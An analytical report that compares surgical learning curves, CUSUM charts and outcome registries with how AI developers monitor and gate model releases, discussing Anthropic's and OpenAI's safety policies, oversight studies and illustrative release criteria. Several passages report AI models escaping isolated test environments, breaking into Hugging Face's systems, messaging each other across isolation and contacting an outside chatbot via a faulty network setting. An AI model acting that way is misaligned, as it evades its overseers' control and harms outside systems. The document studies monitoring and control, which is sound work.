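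Chance alone will eventually set off any such chart. If the true failure rate stays at 2%, this one gives a false alarm about once every 2,500 to 3,000 cases on average. If the rate doubles to 4%, the chart takes about 270 cases on average to signal, by which time about 11 patients have been harmed. A surgeon who does 50 operations a year would take more than five years to do that many. Raising the limit makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. Steiner and colleagues chose a limit of 4.5 for their hospital, which would give one false alarm in about 9,600 patients, or nine years.

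This trade-off is worst for small hospitals. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, simulated charts for German hospitals with 7, 42 or 105 relevant patients a year. At the smallest hospitals, most charts failed to signal within a year even when care had worsened. The official system compared annual averages, so it could take a year and a half to respond to a problem.

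### A surgeon who got worse

Marc de Leval, a heart surgeon at Great Ormond Street in London, operated on 104 newborn babies whose two main arteries were connected to the wrong sides of the heart. One of the first 52 died, then seven of the next 16. In *Analysis of a cluster of surgical failures* (de Leval, Francois and colleagues, 1994), he and his colleagues asked whether this was chance. If the true death rate had been 5%, the probability of seven deaths in 16 operations would have been about six in a million. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence against chance, because they picked out those 16 operations after seeing the deaths, but chance is still a poor explanation.

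They then worked out what an earlier form of the CUSUM chart would have shown at the time. With an acceptable death rate of 2% and an unacceptable one of 5%, the chart would have given an alert at patient 59 and an alarm at patient 64. De Leval had already become worried and visited a more successful hospital after patient 55, so a chart of deaths would not have warned him any sooner.

Counting near misses as well as deaths would have triggered an alert before the run of deaths began. The team defined a near miss as a baby who had to go back on the heart-lung machine after surgeons had tried to disconnect it. A chart of deaths and near misses together, with rates of 5% and 10%, would have given its alert at patient 49 and its alarm at patient 59.

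De Leval's first attempt to fix the problem may have made it worse. After his visits he made less use of phenoxybenzamine, a drug that relaxes blood vessels, and the later analysis suggested the drug had been protecting his patients. After patient 68 he retrained by copying every detail of another surgeon's method, and only one of the next 36 babies died. The risk factors the team examined explained about half of the extra danger during the period of poor results. The team attributed the rest to de Leval's own performance, and he deserves credit for publishing that finding.

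Even a count of deaths can miss some. Newswise's *Very low 30 day mortality can give false sense of complacency* describes a later study of the same operation, with de Leval among its authors. In a 30-year series, 18 patients died between 30 and 90 days after surgery, many of them at home, and a chart that stopped at 30 days would have counted all of them as successes.

### How surgery limits the cost of learning

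Simulators let surgeons make some of their early mistakes without a patient. Sweden does not require trainees to use them, and Young and colleagues want research on whether simulator training shortens the learning curve for gallbladder surgery.

Supervision has somewhat better evidence, including the small Japanese study of gallbladder surgeons. *Mentoring new surgeons* (Mussa, 2016) describes how senior surgeons at Birmingham Children's Hospital routinely mentor new colleagues through the operation that de Leval studied. A heart centre in Vilnius got help from abroad with the same operation. *Early and Late Outcomes after Arterial Switch Operation* reports that 88% of the centre's patients died before the help began, 42% while it lasted and 6% afterwards. These figures cover 127 operations between 1977 and 2020, a period when infant heart surgery improved almost everywhere, so the help probably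 explains only part of the fall in mortality.

Credentialing sets a minimum number of operations a surgeon must do before working alone. The Swedish Surgical Society recommends at least 20 planned gallbladder operations for trainees, and US guidelines recommend 50. Young and colleagues consider 20 too few and would have surgeons operate with an assistant until they have done at least 50. A required number can also lead surgeons to choose a riskier method. Sheetz and colleagues note that some surgeons remove gallbladders with a robot to build their general robotic skills or to meet their hospital's credentialing standard. These patients take on an extra risk of bile duct injury, partly for the benefit of the surgeons' later patients.

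Surgeons can also start with easier patients. When a hospital in Ludwigshafen began keyhole gallbladder removal in 1990, it at first excluded people with acute inflammation or earlier surgery in the upper abdomen. *Complications After Laparoscopic and Conventional Cholecystectomy* (Brune, Schönleben and Omran, 1994) reports complications in 13.3% of the first 30 operations (only four patients), 7.5% of the next 40 and 2% of the remaining 730. Because the hospital accepted harder cases later, these figures probably understate how much the surgeons' skill improved.

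Finally, surgeons can tell patients how experienced they are and how their recent operations have gone, though this is harder than it sounds. De Leval and colleagues considered what the parents of patient 65 should have heard. Six of the previous 64 babies had died (9.4%), including four of the last ten (40%). Parents would surely want to know the recent rate, but ten cases are too few to make it reliable.

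### Who learns when a company releases a model

A surgeon improves from one patient to the next, while a model's weights normally stay the same until the developer changes them. People therefore do most of the learning in an AI release. The developer learns how the model fails, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. Users learn what they can trust it with and when to step in. Outside defenders, such as the partners in Project Glasswing, learn to find and repair flaws before attackers can use them.

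There is very little public evidence about the defenders. Anthropic's count of the flaws they found does not show whether they became quicker at fixing them. A more useful curve would plot each partner's time from finding a flaw to repairing it, month by month.

The best evidence on users comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. In its original default mode, the agent asked for permission before each action, but users could let it proceed without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent between messages from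 the user.)

Anthropic reads this as a change of method, in which people stop checking every step and instead watch for trouble. That is plausible, and senior surgeons supervise trainees in much the same way. But experienced users may also interrupt more because they have switched off approvals and have few other ways to object, or because they attempt harder tasks that need more correction. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the same results under a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". A learning curve for supervision would need to show whether people interrupt at the right moments, which the study did not measure.

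Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment that did test whether people notice danger. While 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with the agent, the researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They refused about 17% of the time when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more other requests.

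This learning curve shows people getting worse with practice, apparently because dozens of harmless requests lead them to approve every one. Ordinary users have a similar habit and approve 97% of permission requests, though most of those requests are probably safe. But when the agent shows them a plan, they reject it 39% of the time. People may supervise better when they have a few meaningful decisions to make than when they have hundreds of trivial ones.

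The experiment has limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' decline happened within a single session, so it does not contradict the February study, which compared people across hundreds of sessions. A user's judgment could improve over a year even if their attention still faded during each session.

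Experience also seems to help people get useful work out of a model, though by less than the raw figures suggest. In a study of Claude's general users, Anthropic (2026) found that conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude itself, if the person had joined at least six months earlier. The gap shrank to 3 points between people doing the same kind of task, and was 4 points after also adjusting for country, model and type of use. These adjustments serve the same purpose as adjusting surgical results for patients' risk. They cannot correct for people who tried Claude, found it unhelpful and left, because those people do not appear among the long-term users.

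Knowledge of the subject may matter more than time spent with the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and counted a session as a verified success if there was evidence such as a passed test. Novices at the task reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and people with intermediate or greater expertise in 28–33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. An AI classifier rated expertise from the same transcripts that showed the outcome, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. Still, a gap this large suggests that a model tested mainly by experts will do better in testing than in general use.

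All these studies come from one company with a product to sell, and most of them are about software, where users can often test the result. Supervising an agent that gives legal or medical advice could be much harder to learn.

### Why an update may restart the curve

The surgeons in the Medicare study already knew how to remove a gallbladder, but when they switched to a robot, they had a higher rate of bile duct injury, and it fell only slowly. Users may have a similar problem with a new version of a model, because they have learned where the old version tends to go wrong and the new one may go wrong elsewhere. If the new version also fails less often, users get less practice at spotting failures and have more reason to stop looking for them.

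Users may carry their trust over from one model to the next rather than becoming cautious again with each release. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when the company released new models, though a growing user base and changes to the product also affected the trend.

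An update probably restarts users' learning curve only partially. They keep general skills, such as writing clear instructions and asking for tests, and may have little to relearn after a small update. A developer could measure how much each update sets users back by comparing experienced users' failure rates in the weeks before and after it.

de Leval and colleagues redrew their chart from the point where the surgeon changed his method, because the earlier results described a different way of operating. A developer should do this after a significant update as well. But developers change their products so often that a chart that restarts every time might never collect enough cases to signal. It would be safer to keep two charts, one for the current version and one that continues across all versions. The new version's chart could also start halfway to the limit, so that it would signal sooner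 if the update had made things worse.

### What a developer would record

The table below is a rough adaptation of surgical practice to an AI agent. No developer is known to keep records in exactly this form.

| Item | What the developer would record | Counterpart in surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Weights, built-in instructions, tools and safeguards | The technique, with each change dated |
| User group | Earlier sessions with the agent and with this version; knowledge of the subject | The surgeon's case number |
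| Task | Type and difficulty, rated before the work begins | The patient's risk before the operation |
| Denominator | Every task attempted, including abandoned ones | Every patient, including those switched to open surgery |
| Failures | Number and severity | Complications and deaths |
| Near misses | Harmful actions that a user or safeguard stopped | A return to the heart-lung machine |
| Supervision | Whether someone approved each step, watched, or left the agent alone | Whether the surgeon had a supervisor |

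Severity needs a scale, because an agent can do anything from overwriting a scratch file to destroying a company's data. Anthropic already uses a scale from 0 to 10 when it reviews sessions its safety systems have flagged. A score of 0 means a local change the user can undo, 7 means damage comparable to deleting records from a live database, and 10 means irreversible harm to a whole company.

Difficulty has to be rated before the results are known, because people can adjust the rating afterwards. Steiner and colleagues warn that surgeons who overestimate their patients' risk, knowingly or not, will always seem to do better than expected. A developer that rated every failed task as unusually hard would have the same advantage. Steiner and colleagues therefore want an independent expert to examine the cases behind any signal, which seems equally sensible for AI.

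Separate figures for each user group matter most when access widens. Suppose 4% of new users' tasks fail, compared with 1% of experienced users' tasks. If new users do a tenth of the tasks, the overall failure rate is 1.3%. If a public release raises their share to half, the overall rate rises to 2.5%, even though the model and each group's failure rate are unchanged. A developer who saw only the overall rate might look for a fault in the model when the better remedy would be to give new users more help.

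An agent can do enough tasks in a day to allow both rare false alarms and quick detection, which no surgeon's caseload allows. For an agent that does 1,000 tasks a day, with the same acceptable and unacceptable failure rates of 2% and 4%, a limit of 2.77 would produce a false alarm about every three days. Raising the limit to about 7.5 would reduce false alarms to roughly one a year, and the chart would still detect a doubling of the failure rate after around 860 tasks, less than a day's work.

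Rare failures are harder to detect. If the acceptable rate is one serious failure per 100,000 tasks and the unacceptable rate is two, a chart with the original limit of 2.77 needs more than half a million tasks on average to detect the difference. It still signals after about 11 failures, as in the surgical example, but that may be far too many when failures are this serious. Tracking near misses would give earlier warning. Dividing the records into many small groups would lengthen the delay, as it does for Germany's smallest hospitals, so a developer would have to combine groups for the rarest harms.

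The greatest difficulty is probably noticing the failures. A surgical team knows when a patient has died on the operating table, but most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command without objecting. Suppose a developer relied on users to report such commands, and users noticed 17% of them at first and 5% later. The reported failure rate would fall by about 70% even if the agent had not improved, and this would look like learning. The developer would therefore need reviewers to check a random sample of sessions, including ones where nobody complained.

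Developers also cannot see all of their models' work. Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so the company can follow a session from beginning to end. When other businesses build agents on its models, Anthropic sees separate requests and has no reliable way to tell which belong to the same session. It therefore cannot reliably count these agents' tasks, and the businesses that run them would have to keep at least part of the record.

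## What should a model have to show before access widens?

Counting a model's failures matters only if somebody has decided beforehand what figure would hold back its release. A condition such as "highly robust safeguards" is hard to fail because the developer can decide what "robust" means after seeing the results. Anthropic's condition for a public release before Fable 5 had this problem. "No serious failure in 300,000 tasks" is much easier to fail, since one serious failure is enough.

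The decision to widen access must also depend on whether the model meets the condition. Companies publish dozens of test results in their system cards, and readers can seldom tell which, if any, would have stopped the release. Whoever judges the result must also be able to refuse wider access. Surgery is a poor template here, because IDEAL's endpoints contain no numbers and surgeons mostly judge for themselves whether they have met those endpoints.

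Governments and companies have accepted most of this in principle. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes developers setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific safeguards at each one, and being ready to pause if the safeguards are missing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the features that company policies share. Twelve companies had such a policy by early 2026. Anthropic, which wrote the first one, has since dropped its promise to pause.

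### Anthropic's thresholds from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's September 2023 policy set required safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, for each level of dangerous capability. If a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training or releasing it. This was a full progression criterion, and it seems to have worked for a while. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic counts the pressure that the old rules put on its teams as a success. The safeguards for the third level, which include classifiers, access controls and better security, took a lot of work to build and are still in place.

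| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Capability levels trigger required safeguards, with a pause if they are not ready |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A written argument replaces tests fixed in advance; full testing every six months instead of three |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The third level's security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause; the strongest safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry; regular risk reports |
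| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; a statement that Anthropic may still pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, can ask for outside review and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The AI research threshold changes again; complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

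Anthropic loosened its testing rules before it loosened the promise itself. After the first year, Anthropic (2026) reviewed its compliance and found several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one area, it had not designed the tests to show the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created much risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking.

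Version 2.0 no longer named the tests in advance. Anthropic would instead argue that each model was far enough from the threshold. It said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. This is a real problem, and surgeons have a similar one when a trial starts too early. But an argument written after the results gives the developer more discretion than a test chosen before them.

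The difficulty was plain by February 2026. If a model could do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that a crossing was getting hard to rule out and that the decision required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the company's policy removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one. Anthropic had published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage anyway, and had promised the same for later models that clearly exceeded the previous one.

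Anthropic's main reason for version 3.0 was that pausing alone would not make the world safe. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore made separate lists of what it would do regardless of its rivals and what it thought the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to keep hostile states from stealing a model's weights moved to the second list.

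Williams and Freund report a second reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI. Crossing a threshold had become so burdensome that Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed it. Any developer that tests its own models will have this incentive, and stricter consequences will strengthen it.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. In the first, it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety, and it must then do at least as well. A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double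 the rate of progress in the field. Version 3.4 specifies that the doubling test is not met if AI speeds research up while other factors slow it down by as much. A model could therefore be doing a very large share of the company's research without triggering either promise.

The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. The board and the trust must also approve if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other companies' models already pose. A risk report must have outside review only if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the trust asks for a review. An outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

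Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. Williams and Freund think the company had let its promise look more binding than it was. The first version already allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second also allowed this when a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The accusation is therefore about half right, because many people did rely on the promise, but Anthropic had always been able to suspend it.

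Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came round to it. They doubt Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not keep. They also welcome the risk reports, which cover models used only inside the company and explain why Anthropic decided to go ahead. But they expect the change to make the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the reports.

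They are probably right about the old promise. Even so, a company that breaks a clear public rule attracts much more attention from journalists and regulators than one that publishes a long report concluding that the risk is high but worth taking. Version 3.0 gives outsiders more information, which is valuable, but hardly any result would oblige Anthropic to hold a model back under it.

Surgeons have faced the same collective problem at least once. American colon surgeons held back from keyhole surgery during its trial, which suggests that voluntary restraint can work if a whole profession joins in.

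### OpenAI's thresholds, safety cases and stage reviews

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds. OpenAI cannot release a model that reaches "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

For each release decision, OpenAI's staff write one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work, as the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads both and recommends whether the model is safe enough to release. The company's leaders, who are overseen by a committee of the board, can reject the recommendation, so the people who study the evidence most closely can't block a release. OpenAI also announced that it might adjust its requirements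 if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025).

The thresholds did affect OpenAI's decisions in the summer of 2026. In July, research models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next major model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave both as reasons for slowing down. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It was keeping its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

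Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was OpenAI's first Critical model. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI deserves credit for acting before it was certain, but it did not say how much evidence would be enough to start the delayed training run.

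OpenAI's longer-term answer is the safety case. In September it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case starts from a claim, such as "our staff can use this model safely", and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support or refute. In this example, the smaller claims are that the model stays within the systems it has permission to use, that a monitor detects it if it strays, and that someone can then stop it before it does damage.

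OpenAI had just had a chance to check the last of these. On 20 September, a model in training used a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the job for two and a half hours. A safety case that relied on a quick stop would have failed on that figure. The company has since built a system that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. (The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice the problem.)

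Unlike a failure rate, a safety case can address dangers that are too rare or too severe to count. Its weakness is that a clever team can build a persuasive argument for a decision it has already made. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a review of both its own behaviour and its safeguards before it enters the next stage. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the document in detail.

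- During research, OpenAI keeps the model off the internet and monitors everything it does. If the monitor detects that the model has reached the internet, the system halts the job automatically.
- Before staff use the model for ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around security restrictions. It also replays records of past coding work to see how the model tends to behave. Staff use is a large step, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code.
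- Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests, attacks the safeguards with automated tools and reviews the alerts from staff use. Outside testers also examine the most capable models.

The automatic halt is a stopping rule, since OpenAI set the trigger in advance and nobody has to meet before it takes effect. The two reviews are closer to IDEAL's stages than anything the company had described before. But 日本時事新聞 mentions no score that a model has to reach in either review, and the Safety Advisory Group only sometimes checks the decisions.

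Outsiders have recently come closer to these decisions. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four research groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of groups but agreed that the scheme fell short of the promise. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. Neither company appears to have given its evaluators the power to stop a release.

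### What a small stage can prove

Suppose a model completes n tasks in a limited release without a single serious failure. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure may simply not have happened yet. If the true rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

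p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and p is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate.

After 30 operations without a death, the true death rate could still be as high as about 10%. To show that keyhole gallbladder removal injured bile ducts in no more than 0.2% of patients, the upper figure for open surgery, a surgeon would need to do 1,500 operations without an injury, which would take 30 years at 50 a year. An AI agent can do 1,500 tasks in a morning, which is the main reason to think numerical criteria could work better for AI than they have for surgery.

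The difficulty is that public use is much larger than any trial. The last column below assumes a model that does a billion tasks a day.

| Uses with no serious failure | 95% upper limit on the rate | Serious failures a day that the limit still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 10 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

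These are upper limits, and the true figures could be far lower. But a developer that goes straight from 300,000 partner tasks to a billion public ones can't rule out 10,000 serious failures on the first day. After n clean tasks, the limit on the expected number of failures in the next m tasks is 3m/n. That limit is 30 if the next stage is ten times as large as the last, compared with 10,000 in this example, where it is more than 3,000 times as large. This is a good reason to widen access in modest steps, even after a stage with no failures.

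The calculation also rests on assumptions that a real release would strain.

The first assumption is that someone notices every failure. Users refused only 13.6% of the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment. If reviewers caught failures no more often than that, 300,000 tasks with no reported failure would provide only as much evidence as about 41,000 tasks in which every failure was caught, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise to roughly 7 in 100,000.

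Tasks must also be independent of one another. 日本時事新聞 reports that in the July incident, agents that were supposed to be isolated left one another messages on a shared internal service. One agent's behaviour could therefore influence another's. If tasks succeed or fail together in batches of 100, 300,000 tasks count as only 3,000 trials, and the limit becomes 1 in 1,000.

The next stage must also resemble the last one, with the same version of the model and a similar mix of users and tasks, but it usually won't. Partners are more expert than the public. Their clean record, like that of Sol's first customers, is also almost no evidence about deliberate misuse, because an attacker looks for the one request in a million that works and then repeats it.

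Finally, the developer has to fix the number of tasks before the trial starts. A criterion of no failures can reject good models, so a developer might prefer a longer trial that allows one or two. The table shows how many tasks a trial would need to show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, and how often a model with a tenth of that rate would pass.

| Serious failures allowed | Tasks needed | Chance that a model with a true rate of 1 in a million passes |
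|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 92% |
| 2 | 630,000 | 97% |

The longer trials reject fewer good models without passing more bad ones. But a developer that plans a trial of 300,000 tasks, sees one failure and then extends it to 474,000 gives a bad model two chances to pass.

No trial of this kind can show that a catastrophe is sufficiently unlikely. If one failure could help someone start a pandemic, even three billion tasks without a failure would offer little reassurance. For such dangers, a developer needs a safety case and direct tests of whether the model has the dangerous ability.

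### An illustrative set of criteria

The criteria below are this report's own, and no company is known to use them. They show how the pieces could fit together. The particular numbers matter less than choosing them before seeing any results. A "serious failure" scores 7 or more on Anthropic's ten-point scale, comparable to deleting records from a live database.

| Step | What the model must show first | What halts or reverses access |
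|---|---|---|
| From isolated tests to 100 staff | No attempt to leave the test environment in 3,000 tasks; monitors catch all of 60 dangerous actions planted by testers | One confirmed attempt to disable monitoring or enter a forbidden system |
| From staff to 50 partner organisations | At most one serious failure in 474,000 staff tasks; monitors catch all of 300 planted actions; outside experts accept the safety case | Any serious failure that nobody can explain; a signal from a CUSUM chart of near misses |
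| From partners to the first public users | At most two serious failures in 6.3 million partner tasks; hired attackers get nothing dangerous from the model that they could not get from models already on sale | A jailbreak above a severity score set in advance; a third serious failure before the trial ends |
| Each wider public step | No more than ten times the daily tasks of the previous step; the failure rate still below the limit | The same triggers, with access returning to the previous step |

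The rule of three also applies to the planted actions. If monitors catch all 60, they probably miss fewer than 5% of such actions, and if they catch all 300, fewer than 1%. Without this check, a clean record might only mean that the monitors missed the bad actions.

The comparison with models already on sale came too late in the dispute over Fable 5. The partner stage should also include a few hundred ordinary volunteers, so that the count covers novices as well as experts.

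The count of tasks starts again if the developer changes the model substantially after a failure, and it leaves out any tasks that weren't logged. Developers would find both rules irritating, but the rules would give them a strong reason to keep good records and stop tinkering with the model.

An outside panel would judge whether the model had met the criteria, publish its reasons and have the power to refuse wider access. The embedded assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic could do this work if the companies gave them that power. The panel would also need published criteria, which the administration's approval of Sol's customers lacked. The developer could always stop widening access sooner than the panel required.

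A panel could make exceptions. NICE once accepted weaker evidence for a procedure when patients had no good alternative. Similarly, a panel could let a power company's security team use a model early because attackers may soon have something just as strong. The exception would apply only to those users.

The two middle steps would take about eight weeks if staff did 20,000 tasks a day and partners did 200,000. Sol and Carbon spent 13 days in their restricted stage. The extra six weeks or so would be a real drawback for the company and for everyone who would have used the model sooner. Companies could shorten the delay by giving more staff access earlier, though this would expose more people and systems before there was much evidence.

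The weakest point of these criteria is deciding which failures count as "serious". Whether a failure scores 6 or 7 is a judgment, and a team that wants to launch will find reasons to give the lower score. The panel would therefore have to score a sample of the failures without knowing how close the model was to its limit.

### Waiting for a date or for evidence

Another approach is to require a delay regardless of what the tests show. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The outline has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. Amodei still opposes stopping AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then take the lead.

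Under the speed limit, a company that had finished training a new frontier model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it for its own AI research. Amodei calls this a "control rod", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait applies inside the company, one step earlier than most of the delays in 2026, and is aimed at models that help build their successors faster and faster. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

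Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two. The effect is small because researchers would keep using the best model they already had, which would be only slightly worse. Such forecasts are very uncertain, but this reason is convincing and doesn't depend much on the details.

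The main advantage of a fixed wait as a gate is that almost anyone can check whether a company has waited 60 days, and the company can't argue its way around the date. A fixed wait also treats all companies alike and removes the incentive to hide a bad test result. But it delays safe models as long as dangerous ones, and it allows a dangerous model to go ahead on day 61.

Running 300,000 tasks would give the same upper limit on the failure rate whether a company took 14 days, at about 21,000 a day, or 60 days, at 5,000 a day. A longer period does help reveal harms that take time to appear, as relapses did in the cervical cancer trial. Outside experts also need time to understand a new model. Two weeks is very little for that, and 60 days seems reasonable.

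OpenAI prefers a gate based on evidence. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's proposal, describes a series of capability thresholds. Every leading developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't specify where the threshold would lie or what would count as passing, and whether the gate would ever stop a developer depends on both.

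Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's plan has had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. In October 2025, David Sacks, who advises President Trump, had already accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture" strategy. Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to serve itself, usually at the expense of smaller rivals.

The same objection can be made to Amodei's plan, and it is a serious one because Anthropic would be helping to write rules for its own competitors. It seems stronger against a rule that requires evidence than against a fixed wait. Large companies can afford safety cases, hired attackers and millions of logged tasks, but a start-up may not. In its own policy, Anthropic asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. A fixed wait requires no paperwork, and it probably hurts the leading company most,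 since its new model would give its researchers the biggest advantage. Investors don't seem to have minded Anthropic's version. Parekh notes that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, which could mean that investors expect the rules to help Anthropic, or only that 14 days is too short to hurt it.

A law could combine a waiting period with criteria for wider access by making the waiting period a minimum. Outside testers would have 60 days with the model, and a model that had not met its criteria by then would stay at its current stage. A start-up could meet simpler criteria if its model was well below the frontier.

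## Could AI have an outcome registry like those in surgery?

Calculating a failure rate requires counting every failure and every use. For some operations, surgeons can do this with registries, which pool results from hundreds of hospitals. AI developers have no equivalent. They must report a few kinds of incident to governments, and they voluntarily publish some others, but nobody outside a company can turn those reports into a rate.

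### How a surgical registry works

National registries of hip and knee replacements are among the most developed. Sweden started one for hips in 1979, Australia followed in 1999, and England and Wales in 2003. After each operation, someone on the surgical team fills in a short form that identifies the patient, the surgeon, the hospital, the reason for the operation and the exact implant. The team doesn't have to report how the patient does afterwards. If the hip fails and a surgeon replaces it, the team fills in another form for this second operation, called a revision. The registry's staff use the patient's identity number to match the two forms and to check death records, so they can count failures without relying on anyone to admit to one.

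Hirst and colleagues advise registries to record as little as possible: the patient, the procedure or device, the diagnosis and the main influences on the outcome, all in standard terms. Busy hospitals leave long forms unfinished. They are more likely to send complete records if they get credit for them and feedback on their own results.

Analysts then have to adjust for how ill the patients were. McCulloch and colleagues think the safest use of this adjustment is to compare a surgeon or hospital with their own earlier record, since comparisons between hospitals can easily be unfair to those that take difficult cases.

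A registry also needs a rule, set in advance, for when to look more closely. Hirst and colleagues suggest a date, a number of patients or a preset safety signal. The Australian joint registry uses a safety signal. If surgeons are revising an implant at twice the rate of others of its type, and chance is an unlikely explanation, analysts repeat the comparison, adjusting for age, sex and other factors. A panel of surgeons then decides whether to name the implant in a public report. Hirst and colleagues want such work to be independently supervised and to cover equivalent devices from every manufacturer.

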